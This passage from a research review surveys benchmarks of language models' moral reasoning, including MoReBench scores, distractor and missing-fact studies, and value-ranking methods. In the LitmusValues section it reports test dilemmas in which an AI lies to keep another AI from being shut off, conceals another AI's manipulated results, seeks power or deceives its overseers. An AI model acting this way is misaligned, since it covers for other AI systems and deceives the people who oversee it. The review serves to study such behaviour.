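The most detailed evidence about analytical competence comes from *MoReBench* (2025), by Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues, who recruited 53 experts in moral philosophy to write criteria for a good analysis of each of 1,000 dilemmas. The model advises a person in 58.6% of the dilemmas and has to decide as an AI agent in the rest. The experts wrote 23,018 criteria, at least 20 for every dilemma, and weighted each from −3 to +3, with negative weights for things a good analysis avoids. A second expert reviewed each dilemma's criteria.

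A response's score is the share of the total weight that it gets right. If a dilemma had only three criteria, weighted +3, +2 and −1, a response that met the first, missed the second and avoided the third would score (3 + 1) / 6, or 67 out of 100. A language model marks the responses. In a check on 100 dilemmas, it agreed with an expert's marks about as often as another expert did.

Chiu and colleagues tested 14 models on 500 of the dilemmas, scoring both their final answers and their *thinking traces*, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. The average score was 55.0 for traces and 72.3 for final answers. The best scores, 70.3 for traces and 77.6 for final answers, both came from versions of Qwen3. Commercial models' traces were generally only summaries of the original reasoning, which may explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 36.1 on its traces and 74.3 on its answers.

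The models did best at avoiding harmful advice and worst at *logical process*, which covers how a response brings conflicting considerations together. Their traces satisfied 81.1% of the criteria for harmlessness and 47.9% of those for logical process. (The paper's main text gives 41.5% for logical process, but its model-by-model results average 47.9%.) Their final answers satisfied more of the logical process criteria, at 64.9%.

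Some of these criteria for weighing considerations are about facts, so a response can fail them without ordering its values wrongly. In one dilemma, an AI tutor at a chess academy must decide whether to give fewer hints to students who have come to depend on them. One criterion for logical process requires a response to consider that students who stop developing their own thinking will do worse in tournaments. Gemini 2.5 Pro's trace covered fairness, the interests of parents and coaches, and a gradual transition, but it failed the criterion because it left out this prediction.

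The experts who designed the benchmark did not regard their models as morally competent. In a post about it for the data company Scale AI, Handoko, Siegel and Lee (2026) wrote that language models do not fundamentally understand the values people project onto them. But a score of 70 is not enough to establish this. Zhu and Lazar object that without a human comparison on the same task, nobody can tell whether a score of 60 is better or worse than a person would get.

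Chiu and colleagues collected a partial comparison. To check that the criteria could separate good reasoning from bad, they asked experts to write analyses of about 500 words for 30 of the dilemmas. The high-quality analyses scored about 53 on average, and a second set defending the opposite conclusions scored about 55. Longer responses have more chances to meet criteria, but length does not explain the whole gap between experts and models. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 65.5 with final answers averaging 2,274 characters, which is less than 500 words of ordinary English. The experts worked on a small sample and argued for conclusions they had not chosen, so they might do better under other conditions. Still, given their scores, it is hard to treat 70 as a poor result.

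In a different comparison, Zhu and Lazar gave models the experts' task of writing criteria. On 100 dilemmas, Gemini 2.5 Pro's lists captured 83.6% of the content of the experts' lists, GPT-5.4's captured 88.0% and Claude Opus 4.6's captured 89.0%. The same models scored between 68.2 and 71.9 when they wrote ordinary analyses of these dilemmas. Zhu and Lazar infer that the models knew most of what the experts knew but did not put all of it into a single answer.

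Much smaller models did almost as well, which weakens this evidence. LLaMA 3.1 8B captured 86.2% of the experts' content, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro did, though it scored only 53.5 on its analyses. Zhu and Lazar take this to mean that even small models have plenty of moral knowledge. It could also mean that a list of fairly generic considerations will match most of what an expert writes. Zhu and Lazar did not measure how much of one expert's list a second expert, working independently, would capture, which would help decide between these explanations.

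The models also listed far more considerations of their own than the experts did, but about four-fifths of the surplus concerned practical wisdom, framing or intellectual humility, such as reminders to separate facts from assumptions or to suggest concrete steps. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that some of this may not count as substantive moral content. The experts listed slightly more unique criteria about consequences, harms and benefits (917 to the models' 878), and their lead was larger for effects on careers and institutions. The models listed deception and dignity more often.

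Zhu and Lazar's remaining evidence is that the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3 after they rewrote the criteria that were too specific. GPT-5.4 proposed the changes and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed them, although both were among the models being scored. Favouritism probably explains little of the rise, because every model gained between 16.8 and 20.8 points. The larger problem is that the revised criteria barely separate strong models from weak ones. Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scored 89.0, while Claude Sonnet 4 scored 84.2.

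The reply therefore rebuts the claim that MoReBench shows that models are bad at moral reasoning, but it is weaker evidence that they are good at it. Zhu and Lazar say that the method cannot test whether a recommendation follows from the analysis, or whether a model makes its judgments for the right reasons.

Two smaller experiments by Chiu and colleagues bear more directly on the sources of error. In one, they compared the models' scores with how highly each model ranked 16 values, such as privacy and care, and found no significant correlation. With only 14 models, they could easily have missed a moderate correlation. But if the result holds, models with quite different value orderings can score equally well on reasoning, and a high score does not rule out priority errors.

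In the other experiment, they replaced the thinking traces of three models with arguments written by experts. When the argument opposed a model's original choice, the model changed its choice in 81% to 92% of cases. When the argument supported the original choice, the model changed it in at most 10%. This suggests that a model's reasoning influences its verdict, a link that Snoswell and colleagues had found nobody was testing. However, a sceptic could conclude that a model that follows whichever competent argument appears in its reasoning may have no settled ordering of values.

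### What would settle the matter

Part of the disagreement comes from definitions. *Language Model Moral Competence*, from Lazar's MINT Lab, notes that each benchmark measures moral competence differently, so researchers reach different conclusions about the same ability. The two sides disagree less about what evidence they would like to see.

May wants to know whether a model responds to morally relevant considerations and ignores the rest. Researchers could test the home-care assistant for this by writing an unfamiliar version of the case and varying the danger of the missed dose, the day of the week and the format of the question. A competent assistant would change its decision only when the danger changed enough to matter. Consistent success on many new cases like this would support a claim of competence in May's sense, and frequent failure would count against Lazar's claim that models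 already reason well about single cases. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* proposes a harder version, in which the noblest-sounding answer conflicts with the action that logically follows.

To test analytical competence, Zhu and Lazar want people and models to analyse the same dilemmas, with markers who accept more than one reasonable line of argument. If experts clearly outperformed the models under those conditions, that would count against the optimistic reading of MoReBench. Testing practical competence requires evidence from agents that act. Lazar looks for judgements that fit together across cases, match what the agent does, and hold up in situations unlike its training. Snoswell and colleagues would also give the agent realistic, unfiltered information and the chance to seek more. Libert and colleagues would avoid the need for a human baseline by testing structural conditions, such as stability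 under rewording, before anyone decides which values the agent should have.

Pluralism would remain a problem even if models passed all these tests. Haas and colleagues want separate tests for different cultures, while Lazar would accept any view within a reasonable range, which someone has to set. Models also handle some moral outlooks better than others. When Chiu and colleagues told models to reason within a particular theory, the models' reasoning traces scored an average of 65.9 for Kantian ethics, 64.8 for utilitarianism, and 58.0 for virtue ethics.

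None of this evidence would satisfy someone who reserves competence for agents that feel concern for others, because a machine could pass every test without feeling any. That stronger sense matters for responsibility and moral status, but engineers do not need it to classify a wrong decision. They can test whether the home-care assistant would have called a nurse if it had read the hospital's letter, without knowing whether it cares about the client.

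## How well models find relevant facts and notice missing ones

Overlooking a relevant fact and failing to notice that one is missing are different failures, and they need different tests. To test moral sensitivity, researchers include an important fact among unimportant ones and check whether the model picks it out. To test gap recognition, they leave the fact out and check whether the model asks for it. A model could do well on one test and badly on the other. Researchers have studied moral sensitivity far more than gap recognition.

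### Tidy stories and cluttered ones

Kilov and colleagues examined both abilities in two experiments, each with 12 short stories. The stories in the first experiment came from published research. In one, Heinz cannot afford the only drug that would save his wife, and the druggist will not lower the price. Six models from 2024 and early 2025 answered five questions about each story: which features matter morally (up to five), how much weight each deserves out of 100, why each matters, what the character should do, and what other information would be relevant. Four to six members of the public answered the same questions about each story, and the researchers compared the models' answers with the best set of human answers.

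Another 590 people compared the answers in pairs, choosing separately which was better at identifying relevant features, weighting them, giving reasons, reaching a conclusion and identifying missing information. Kilov and colleagues turned these choices into five Bradley–Terry scales, one for each criterion, with the lay answers set at zero. On the published stories, no model did significantly worse than lay people on any criterion, and GPT-4o did significantly better on all of them except reaching a conclusion. Its score of 0.33 for identifying features corresponds to an expected win rate of about 58% against the lay answers.

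The stories in the second experiment came from an unpublished collection, so the models could not have learned them in training. The researchers had GPT-4o remove morally loaded words and surround the important facts with irrelevant detail. One story is about Ethan, a cat rescue volunteer who visits a family that wants to adopt a cat. It is a warm day, a train passes and dogs bark. The family's three children are thin, wear threadbare clothes and try to hug him. Ethan reports that the home is unsuitable for a cat and describes what he saw to his boss, who tells him to keep it to himself. The story never uses a word like "neglect". In this experiment, 586 people judged the answers, some of which professional philosophers had written.

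| Question | Published stories | Cluttered stories |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying relevant features | 4 models better than lay people | 3 models worse |
| Weighting them | 3 better | 2 worse |
| Giving reasons | 1 better | No difference |
| Reaching a conclusion | 1 better | No difference |
| Identifying missing information | 4 better | 1 better |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score for identifying features changed the most, from 0.14 on the published stories to −0.35 on the cluttered ones, so its expected share of wins against lay people fell from about 53% to 41%. Gemini 1.5 Flash (−0.21) and DeepSeek V3 (−0.14) also did worse than lay people on the cluttered stories.

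Claude and Gemini were also significantly worse at weighting features in these stories, with scores of −0.34 and −0.17. These scores may not reflect badly ordered values, because each model weighted only the features it had listed. If a model left out the children's thinness, it gave all 100 points to other features, and judges could reasonably call the weights poor even if the model's values were fine. But a model might also leave out a feature because it gives such things little weight. Kilov and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot separate one ability from another, because each answer depended on the one before. They recommend giving every model the same input at each stage, which here would mean supplying a list of features before asking for weights.

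The clutter may not explain all of the fall in scores. The second experiment also used unfamiliar stories, different people to write the lay answers, and judges who lived mostly in Britain rather than North America. Each experiment set its own lay answers at zero, so the models' scores would have fallen if the second group of lay people had written better answers. The judges also disagreed a good deal. On average, 73% of them sided with the majority, when random choices would give a figure somewhat above 60%. The philosophers did no better than lay people on any question, perhaps because they have no special skill at this task or because the judges could not recognise it.

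### Stories that should make no difference

A more direct way to test the effect of irrelevant material is to add it to a dilemma and see whether the model's choice changes. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues did this in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026), using 30 very short stories and 30 images. Ten of each were pleasant, ten neutral and ten unpleasant. A pleasant story might describe a picnic, a neutral one getting ready for work and an unpleasant one a foul smell. Psychologists have reported that such things affect people too. In one experiment, shoppers were more helpful when they could smell something pleasant.

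In the main test, a model read one of the stories and then a choice between two actions. The test included 687 easy choices, such as whether to help or ignore the victim of a hit-and-run, and 680 hard ones, such as whether to respect a relative's wish for assisted suicide. When one action followed a moral rule and the other broke it, the researchers measured how much probability the model gave to the first.

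The largest effect was on Llama 3.2 3B, a small model. In the easy cases, unpleasant stories lowered the probability of the moral action by more than 30 percentage points on average, but pleasant and neutral stories lowered it too. The largest difference between unpleasant and neutral stories for any model in these cases was only a little over 10 points. Much of the 30-point fall therefore seems to have come from putting unrelated text before the dilemma, whatever its tone.

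GPT-4.1, the only large model in the study, was steadier than the smaller ones. Unpleasant stories made it less likely to choose the moral action in the easy cases but had no significant effect on how it judged other people's conduct. Shaw and colleagues tested such judgements on 500 brief everyday situations and 250 longer posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Qwen3-4B, another small model, became over 20 points more likely to call the everyday situations wrong after an unpleasant story. Images had weaker effects than text, and their largest average fall from the baseline was 1.14 points.

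Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably reduce the effect, and increased it in two of them. Letting a model reason before answering reduced the effect but did not remove it. Qwen3-4B's written reasoning suggests one cause. After a story about an untidy roommate, the reasoning covered whether the user might be in a bad mood and what someone in that mood would be likely to do. The story is relevant to predicting how a person will behave, but not to judging how they ought to behave.

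This study shows that irrelevant text can change small models' moral choices, but it is weak evidence that they miss relevant facts. Both the scenario and the options mention the hit-and-run victim, so a model that chooses to ignore him is unlikely to have overlooked him. The irrelevant text may have changed how the model weighed his needs, or led it to predict behaviour instead of judging it. A test of moral sensitivity has to examine which features of the scenario the model identifies, as well as what it chooses.

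### A larger test with newer models

*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (July 2026), by several of the researchers who ran the 12-story experiments, compares those features directly. It introduces MORPH-1K, a set of 1,000 cases written by GPT-5.4. The cases cover four social settings, from personal relationships to the treatment of outsiders, and five kinds of moral concern: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity.

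Eight newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, listed every morally relevant feature they could find in each case, with and without added noise. The noise was one of Shaw and colleagues' short stories, irrelevant details within the case, or an earlier chat about something else. A morally sensitive model should list the same features in every version.

To compare two lists, the researchers used an *embedding model*, which turns a piece of text into a long series of numbers (here 4,096 of them) so that texts with similar meanings get similar series. They measured closeness by cosine similarity:

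similarity(**x**, **y**) = (**x** · **y**) / (|**x**| × |**y**|)

The similarity score is 1 when the two series point in the same direction and lower when they diverge. For each feature in one list, the researchers found the closest feature in the other, then averaged these best scores. They compared the lists in both directions because the lists often had different lengths.

Lists of moral features tend to sound alike even when the cases are unrelated, so the similarity scores need a baseline. For each model, the researchers calculated the average similarity between its lists for 500 pairs of unrelated cases. This *floor* ranged from 0.57 to 0.69 across models. The average similarity between lists for clean and noisy versions of the same case was between 0.80 and 0.86, and every model exceeded its own floor by at least about 0.16 under every kind of noise. The researchers also tested Qwen2.5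 0.5B, a tiny model they expected to do badly. Several of its scores were at or below 0.61, the average floor for the main models, so the measure can detect failure.

In most conditions, the noise changed how many features the models listed. The researchers think this mainly reflects format, since a model might list "harm to the children" as one item or split it into hunger and cold. They acknowledge that some of the changes could instead be real moral differences that their measure is too coarse to detect.

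Suppose, for example, that a model lists ten features for the clean case. In the noisy version, nine of them have a close match, each scoring 0.86, but one is missing, and the feature nearest to it scores only 0.61. The average is (9 × 0.86 + 0.61) / 10 = 0.835, still well above every floor. If the missing feature were the change to the client's prescription, the home-care assistant could pass this test and still leave her in danger.

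The researchers also caution that stable lists can still be wrong. For example, a model that produced the same generic list for every case would look perfectly stable. Their floor helps detect such a model, because its lists for unrelated cases would be just as similar, but it does not help detect a model that misses the same important feature in both versions. The researchers rely on earlier studies for evidence that models identify the right features in clean cases, and they recommend occasional checks on the quality of the lists.

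### Why the results differ

Better models probably explain part of the difference. Three of the four models in Shaw and colleagues' main tests had only three or four billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The main MORPH-1K models were all newer, and the MORPH-1K researchers had them reason at length before answering. But Shaw and colleagues also found that larger models were sometimes more easily distracted than smaller ones in the same family, so size is not a complete explanation.

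The number of cases matters too. A model that handles two or three of 12 stories badly can get a much lower score. In a set of 1,000 cases, a few odd ones make little difference, but the average can hide a serious failure in a small group of cases.

The tests also differ in how easy the relevant facts are to recognise. For MORPH-1K, the researchers favoured cases with the strongest moral vocabulary, and GPT-5.4 had to keep the original wording when it added irrelevant details, so the moral features were still plainly labelled. Kilov and colleagues had removed such labels, so a model had to infer that thin children in torn clothes might need help. They also let models list only five features, so an irrelevant one could displace an important one, whereas MORPH-1K set no limit. The hospital's letter would probably give a new dose and a date without any moral language, so the experiment by Kilov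 and colleagues resembles the assistant's situation more closely.

A study of Reddit posts supports the view that the type of change matters. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, gave four models 2,939 real dilemmas in which the writer asks who is to blame. Removing a sentence, changing a trivial detail or adding an irrelevant one changed only 7.5% of verdicts. That is about what chance would produce, since verdicts changed on 4–13% of the posts when the models were given the same text again. One of the four was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the weakest model at finding features in the cluttered stories, so the use of newer models in MORPH-1K is unlikely to be the only reason for the better results there.

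Retelling the posts from another point of view changed 24.3% of verdicts. In one version, a third-person narrator described the events and called the writer "the main person". Van Nuenen and Sachdeva designed these retellings to preserve the moral conflict, and two reviewers who checked 100 altered posts of all kinds agreed that it was unchanged. But someone telling their own story has an interest in the verdict, and a reader might reasonably trust their account less than a neutral report. Some of the changes in verdict may therefore be sensible.

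The wording of the task had an even larger effect. In a sample of 1,200 posts and altered versions, two formats that both required a fixed verdict produced the same verdict only 67.6% of the time. Studies that ask for a choice, a verdict or a list of features will therefore probably disagree somewhat, even if they test the same models on the same cases.

### Finding facts in video

In all these tests, someone had already described the situation in words and chosen what to mention. With video, the model must do more of this itself. *NORA* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on still frames from about five seconds of video, filmed by a person wearing a camera. The models had to list the relevant visible facts, give reasons based on them, and propose reasonable next actions for the wearer. Human annotators did the same for 190 clips, allowing several reasonable actions in each.

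The benchmark, NoRA, scores how well a model's actions match the annotators' (*A*), how well its facts match (*F*), and how well it connects the right facts and reasons to each action (*S*). It combines them for each clip as follows:

*R* = (*A* × *F* × *S*)^(1/3)

The formula multiplies the three scores, so high scores on two cannot make up for a very low score on the third. GPT-5.2 had the highest overall score, 0.385, with 0.368 for actions, 0.423 for facts and 0.379 for connections. Qwen3-VL 30B nearly matched it on facts, at 0.403, but scored only 0.283 for actions. Most models scored highest on facts and often lowest on actions. Two people who annotated the same clips agreed about equally on facts (0.82) and actions (0.81), so the models' lower scores for actions are probably not just because actions are harder to match.

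These results suggest that finding relevant facts is not the main difficulty in NoRA, but models still miss some important ones. In one clip, the wearer has picked up a badminton shuttlecock and is holding it out to a player nearby. Qwen3-VL 8B suggested serving it over the net. It had recognised the game but missed the handover, which determined what to do next. The models were also worse at finding the facts that supported their chosen action than relevant facts in the scene as a whole. The home-care assistant would show the same weakness if it listed the hospital's letter but ignored it when choosing an action.

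The scores measure how well a model's actions match the annotators' lists. They are not percentages of correct decisions, because the lists leave out some reasonable actions and a model loses points for proposing one of those. Three people who each named an immediate action for 30 of the clips scored 0.257 for matching the annotators' actions. The models scored from 0.281 to 0.386 when they simply named a next action, though on the full set of clips. Li and colleagues do not treat this as a fair comparison of people and models, but it shows that a low score need not mean poor judgement. NoRA also provides little evidence about serious moral decisions, since clips of mowing a lawn or playing badminton mostly involve ordinary safety and courtesy. The input is still partly curated, because an annotator chose the moment when a decision was needed.

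### Noticing that a fact is missing

Kilov and colleagues' fifth question provides some evidence about how well models notice missing information. On the published stories, judges thought DeepSeek V3 (0.22), Llama 3.3 (0.20), GPT-4o (0.17) and Gemini 1.5 Flash (0.16) were better than lay people at identifying further information that might matter. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 were no different from lay people. On the cluttered stories, only Gemini kept its advantage, although it was worse than lay people at finding the relevant facts in those stories. This suggests that a model can be good at noticing missing information without being good at finding relevant facts, but one model and 12 stories are not enough to establish this.

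The question also stated that more information might be relevant. Nobody tells the home-care assistant that its records may be out of date, so it has to consider that possibility unprompted. Models do seem to take into account, in general, that facts can be uncertain. Zhu and Lazar compared models' and philosophers' criteria for analysing dilemmas and counted 829 points about uncertainty and the limits of one's perspective that appeared only in the models' lists, against 285 that appeared only in the philosophers'. But it is easier to write that a good analysis should allow for uncertainty than to notice which fact is missing from a particular case.

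Several studies could have tested whether models notice missing facts but were not designed to. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva offered their models the Reddit forum's verdict for "more information needed", but the models did not use it reliably when they had to choose from a fixed list. However, the posts were at least 1,000 characters long, and many may have contained enough information for a verdict. Sauter and Schirmer note that their models had to choose between two actions and could not ask for clarification. *HelpBench* (2026) evaluates advice about privacy, safety and security. It found potentially problematic or harmful advice in one in ten responses, often because the model had not taken the user's context into account, but it leaves open when a model should ask about that context before answering.

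Litvak and Liu (2026), in *The Severance Problem*, come closest to testing the assistant's situation. They wrote 30 requests for advice and profiles of 10 fictional people who might make them. Some requests have clear moral stakes, such as when to move a parent with dementia into a care home, or whether to confront a withdrawn child after finding dark poetry on the child's phone. For each request, they marked two or three missing facts that could change which advice was safe, and three to five that would help tailor the answer. If someone wants to train for a marathon, for example, a heart condition could make ordinary advice dangerous, while their available time only affects which plan is best.

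Five models received the requests without the profiles. GPT-5.2, which saw the profiles and the marked facts, assessed their replies. The models mentioned an average of 1.75 to 2.55 unknown facts about the person per reply. In a separate run, Claude Sonnet 4 asked about only 19% of the marked facts.

It is hard to say how bad 19% is. One of the 30 requests is about what to have for dinner, and few people would want to answer six questions first. A model can also deal with a missing fact without asking about it, such as by telling anyone with chest pain to see a doctor before training. GPT-5.2 judged 4.7% of Claude's replies and 14.3% to 19.0% of the other models' replies harmful, so most replies were not harmful even though the models had asked about few of the facts.

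Claude's share rose from 19% to 40% when its instructions listed six areas of the person's life as unknown and told it to ask about them if they mattered. Some increase was inevitable because the instructions called for questions. But the list did not identify which facts mattered for a given request, so Claude must have been able to work out many of the right questions without normally asking them.

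A little information about a person may make a model too confident. When Litvak and Liu added a short summary of each profile, all five models mentioned fewer unknown facts. Llama 3.3 70B's average fell from 1.76 to 1.09. Part of this fall is appropriate, because the summary supplied some of those facts. But the share of replies with false or invented details about the person also rose, from at most 1% to between 3.7% and 11.7%. In one case, the summary mentioned occasional chest tightness, so Claude Sonnet 4 showed a failure of moral sensitivity when it recommended marathon training to relieve stress without mentioning the symptom.

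Two people checked GPT-5.2's assessments by comparing 50 pairs of replies, and agreed with it 97% of the time about which reply mentioned more unknown facts. This supports GPT-5.2's counts, but the results also depend on which facts Litvak and Liu chose to mark. The people and their requests were invented, and each model replied only once in the main test. Thirty requests for advice are weak evidence about whether models ask for missing facts, compared with the thousands of cases in studies of moral sensitivity. They are even weaker evidence about agents, which could often look up a fact without asking anyone.

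Outside ethics, researchers can test more precisely whether models notice missing facts. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) gives models problems with missing variables and tests whether they identify those variables, ask for them in as few turns as possible, and stop once they can solve the problem. The structure of each problem determines which variables the model needs. In a moral decision, the facts an agent needs also depend on its values. An assistant that weights autonomy too heavily, for example, has no reason to phone the pharmacy. A model that fails to ask in a moral test may therefore have missed the gap, or noticed it but given the matter too little weight to ask.

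## What tests show about how models rank values

Researchers estimate how much weight models give to different values by fitting rankings to the choices the models make when two values conflict.

### From choices to a ranking

In *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) use a version of this method that they call LitmusValues. They took 16 values, such as privacy, care and truthfulness, from Anthropic's and OpenAI's documents on how their models should behave. They then wrote 1,040 short questions, such as whether the model would lie about another AI's intentions to keep that AI from being shut off. Claude 3.5 Sonnet turned each question into ten detailed dilemmas, and the researchers sampled 3,000 of these. In one, an AI discovers that a second AI has manipulated its test results, but exposing it would halt clinical trials that are helping dying patients.

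Claude 3.5 Sonnet also named the values behind each of the two possible actions. For example, reporting the manipulation serves truthfulness, while hiding it serves the value of protecting the patients. Human annotators checked 150 of the dilemmas and rated how well the values matched the actions, giving an average of 4.25 out of 5.

If a model reports the manipulation, truthfulness scores a win over protection. The researchers turned each model's wins and losses into an Elo rating for every value, as chess federations do for players. On the usual Elo scale, a value rated *d* points above another should beat it with this probability:

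P(win) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula in different units, with a gap of 0.4 in log-odds equal to about 70 Elo points.

The leading models of early 2025 all ranked privacy first or second and put creativity, adaptability and learning near the end. But Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3 ranked care in their top three, while GPT-4.1 ranked it tenth and Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked it eleventh. In one dilemma, an AI writing teacher has instructions to grade only technique, and a student's essay contains a coded cry for help about life at home. Of these four models, only Gemini and DeepSeek chose to tell a human supervisor.

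Letting models reason for longer made little difference to their rankings. Whom the outcome affected mattered more. Averaged over ten models, justice ranked 6.9 places higher when the outcome affected people than when it affected other AI systems, and truthfulness ranked 3.8 places lower. Some of this may be sensible, since it is unclear what justice towards software would involve. But it means that the single rank for justice averages two very different ranks.

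Chiu and colleagues also asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet directly which of two values mattered more. They compared these stated rankings with the rankings from the dilemmas using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. The correlation was −0.12 for GPT-4o and −0.32 for Claude, so the stated rankings were almost useless for predicting the models' choices. Both models, for example, ranked privacy 14th out of 16 when asked directly but first in the dilemmas. The dilemmas don't quite show how the models rank values in action either, because each model only wrote down what it would do in a fictional case and had no means of doing it.

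### Rankings as a warning sign

The researchers hoped that a model's ranking of values could give early warning of dangerous behaviour. For each value, they compared how often the model's chosen action was risky when the value supported that action and when it did not. Actions supported by truthfulness were 0.22 times as likely as others to involve seeking power. Actions supported by care were 1.69 times as likely as others to involve deception and 1.98 times as likely to violate someone's privacy. For example, a carer might tell a white lie or read a patient's letters.

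Some of these ratios probably result from how the researchers built the test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the dilemmas and labelled both the values and the risks, and it would be odd to label an action both truthful and deceptive. HarmBench, a separate benchmark, provides better evidence because it tests whether models help malicious users with things like cybercrime, which the dilemmas did not cover. Across 28 models, those that ranked privacy, truthfulness or respect higher tended to be safer on HarmBench (correlations of 0.40 to 0.51), while those that ranked care, learning or sustainability higher tended to be less safe (−0.48 to −0.55).

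The other ten values showed no significant correlation. With 16 values to test, chance alone would produce about one significant result, so six are hard to attribute to chance. But many of the 28 models come from the same few families, which makes them weaker evidence than 28 unrelated models would be. The ranking may also be a by-product of heavy safety training, which could raise both a model's concern for privacy and its refusal rate. If the link with care is real, it shows that a model can order its values badly by ranking a good value too high.

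### The same values in different cases

*Growth First, Care Second?* (Chen, Choi and colleagues, 2026) used real dilemmas instead of generated ones, taken from 5,728 posts on four Reddit advice forums, one each for women, men, careers and friendship. Each post described a choice between two options, such as moving to a city or staying in a small town. GPT-4o named the main value behind each option, and the researchers grouped these 2,288 values into four categories: exploration and growth, achievement and impact, security and stability, and benevolence and connection. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini 2.5 Flash then chose between the options.

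A value's score was its average win rate against the other three. "Benevolence and connection" came last for all three models. "Exploration and growth" beat both connection and security, and its difference from achievement was not statistically significant. The models adjusted somewhat to the forum, giving security more weight and growth less in the women's forum than in the careers forum. Chen and colleagues worry that advice like this, given to millions of people, could push them towards self-development at the expense of their relationships.

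Assessing that worry requires comparing the models' choices with what a wise human adviser would say. People often write to friendship and relationship forums because something has gone wrong, so the option that GPT-4o labels "commitment" may mean staying with someone who treats them badly. Choosing the other option would then count against connection even if it was good advice. The researchers acknowledge another simplification, since a real option seldom serves just one value.

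The results also look like the reverse of those from LitmusValues, where creativity, adaptability and learning came last and two of the leading models put care near the top. The tests differ in their models, their definitions of the values and the stakes of their dilemmas. Creativity often favours the dangerous option when the dilemma is about an AI that might deceive its overseers, while growth favours applying for a better job when the dilemma is about a dull one.

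A model with fixed weights could produce this kind of reversal. The home-care assistant with the correct weights respects a refusal when the probability of danger is below about 0.43 and otherwise calls a nurse. Suppose a researcher writes 100 versions of the case, and the probability is below 0.43 in 80 of them. The assistant favors autonomy in 80% of the comparisons, so autonomy ranks first even though it has less than half the weight of wellbeing. If the probability is above 0.43 in 80 of them, wellbeing ranks first. Researchers therefore cannot conclude from a value's rank that a model weights it wrongly without examining what was at stake in the cases.

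The format of the question can also affect the results. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models' answers to a psychological questionnaire with their open-ended answers to concrete conflicts. The questionnaire covers ten values from a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. It describes people with different outlooks, such as someone who thinks everyone should have equal opportunities, and asks how far the model shares each outlook. GPT-4o scored each open-ended answer from 1 to 6 on how well it fitted a given value.

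Tradition and benevolence (care for people close to oneself) scored higher in the concrete conflicts than on the questionnaire for all ten models, by 0.78 and 0.64 points on average. Conformity fell by 0.99 points on average and dropped in nine models. Universalism (concern for all people and for nature) fell by 0.53 and dropped in eight. The models rated themselves on the questionnaire, while GPT-4o rated them on the conflicts. This difference probably explains little of the change, because GPT-4o's ratings of the questionnaire answers correlated at 0.87 with the models' own. A survey of a model's ideals is therefore a poor guide to what it will recommend in a particular dispute.

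Zhang and colleagues also had the models argue in assigned roles, such as a security official or a civil-rights activist in a dispute about mass surveillance to prevent terrorism. In 93 of the 100 combinations of ten models and ten values, the value scored highest when the model's role favoured it, lowest when the role opposed it, and in between when the model had no role. This shows that the models were following an instruction more than changing their values, but the difference may not matter for an agent at work. If a care company instructs its assistant to champion clients' independence, the assistant will make decisions using the value weights that go with that role.

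### Whether there is a stable ordering to be wrong

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) argued that models do have an ordering of values, not just a habit of producing suitable text. One might doubt this because context can rearrange a model's priorities so easily. They gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked which outcome the model would prefer. They then tested whether one scale could account for all of a model's answers.

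Their scale differs slightly from Bradley–Terry. It treats the value of each outcome to the model as a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², which allows for some wavering. The probability that the model prefers *x* to *y* is then:

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (*μ*ₓ − *μ*ᵧ) / √(*σ*ₓ² + *σ*ᵧ²) )

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts the gap between the means into a probability. If the means are 1 apart and each variance is 0.5, the model should prefer *x* about 84% of the time.

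The scale fitted larger models better than smaller ones. Larger models also produced fewer cycles, in which a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z*, and *z* to *x*. The largest models produced cycles in less than 1% of triples, compared with 25% for random choices. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems emerge in language models as they grow, and that some of these values are alarming. They calculated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although it may deny any such preference when asked directly.

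That ratio is less well supported than the finding about cycles. The researchers assumed that the value of saving lives rises with the logarithm of their number, so each tenfold increase adds the same amount. If that amount is small, even a slight preference between two countries implies a large exchange rate. The models also didn't always follow the scale when they could answer freely. For instance, when asked which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named their top-rated option a little over 60% of the time.

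A single scale can fit a fixed list of choices without showing how a model would treat a new choice. To test this, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, took statements of outcomes from the earlier study and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three progressively worse and three progressively better versions of each. Versions of a statement about a recession, for example, could range from a very deep recession to a very mild one. After checks by people and by GPT-5.5, the researchers kept 100 of these seven-step ladders.

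Each model then compared every step of every ladder with 30 unrelated statements, 20 times each. As a ladder's outcome improves, a model should choose it over any given statement at least as often as before. For each pairing of a ladder and a statement, the researchers counted a model as coherent only if the outcome's win rate never fell from one step to the next. Win rates of 10%, 20%, 35%, 50%, 48%, 75% and 90% would fail because of the drop from 50% to 48%.

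On average, 59.5% of these sequences passed, so models broke the expected order about 40% of the time. The failures did not come from confusion about which step was better, because the models picked the better of two steps on the same ladder in 97% of direct comparisons. These are the results for the models that the researchers tested with reasoning both off and on:

| Model | Sequences that never fell, reasoning off | Reasoning on |
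|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
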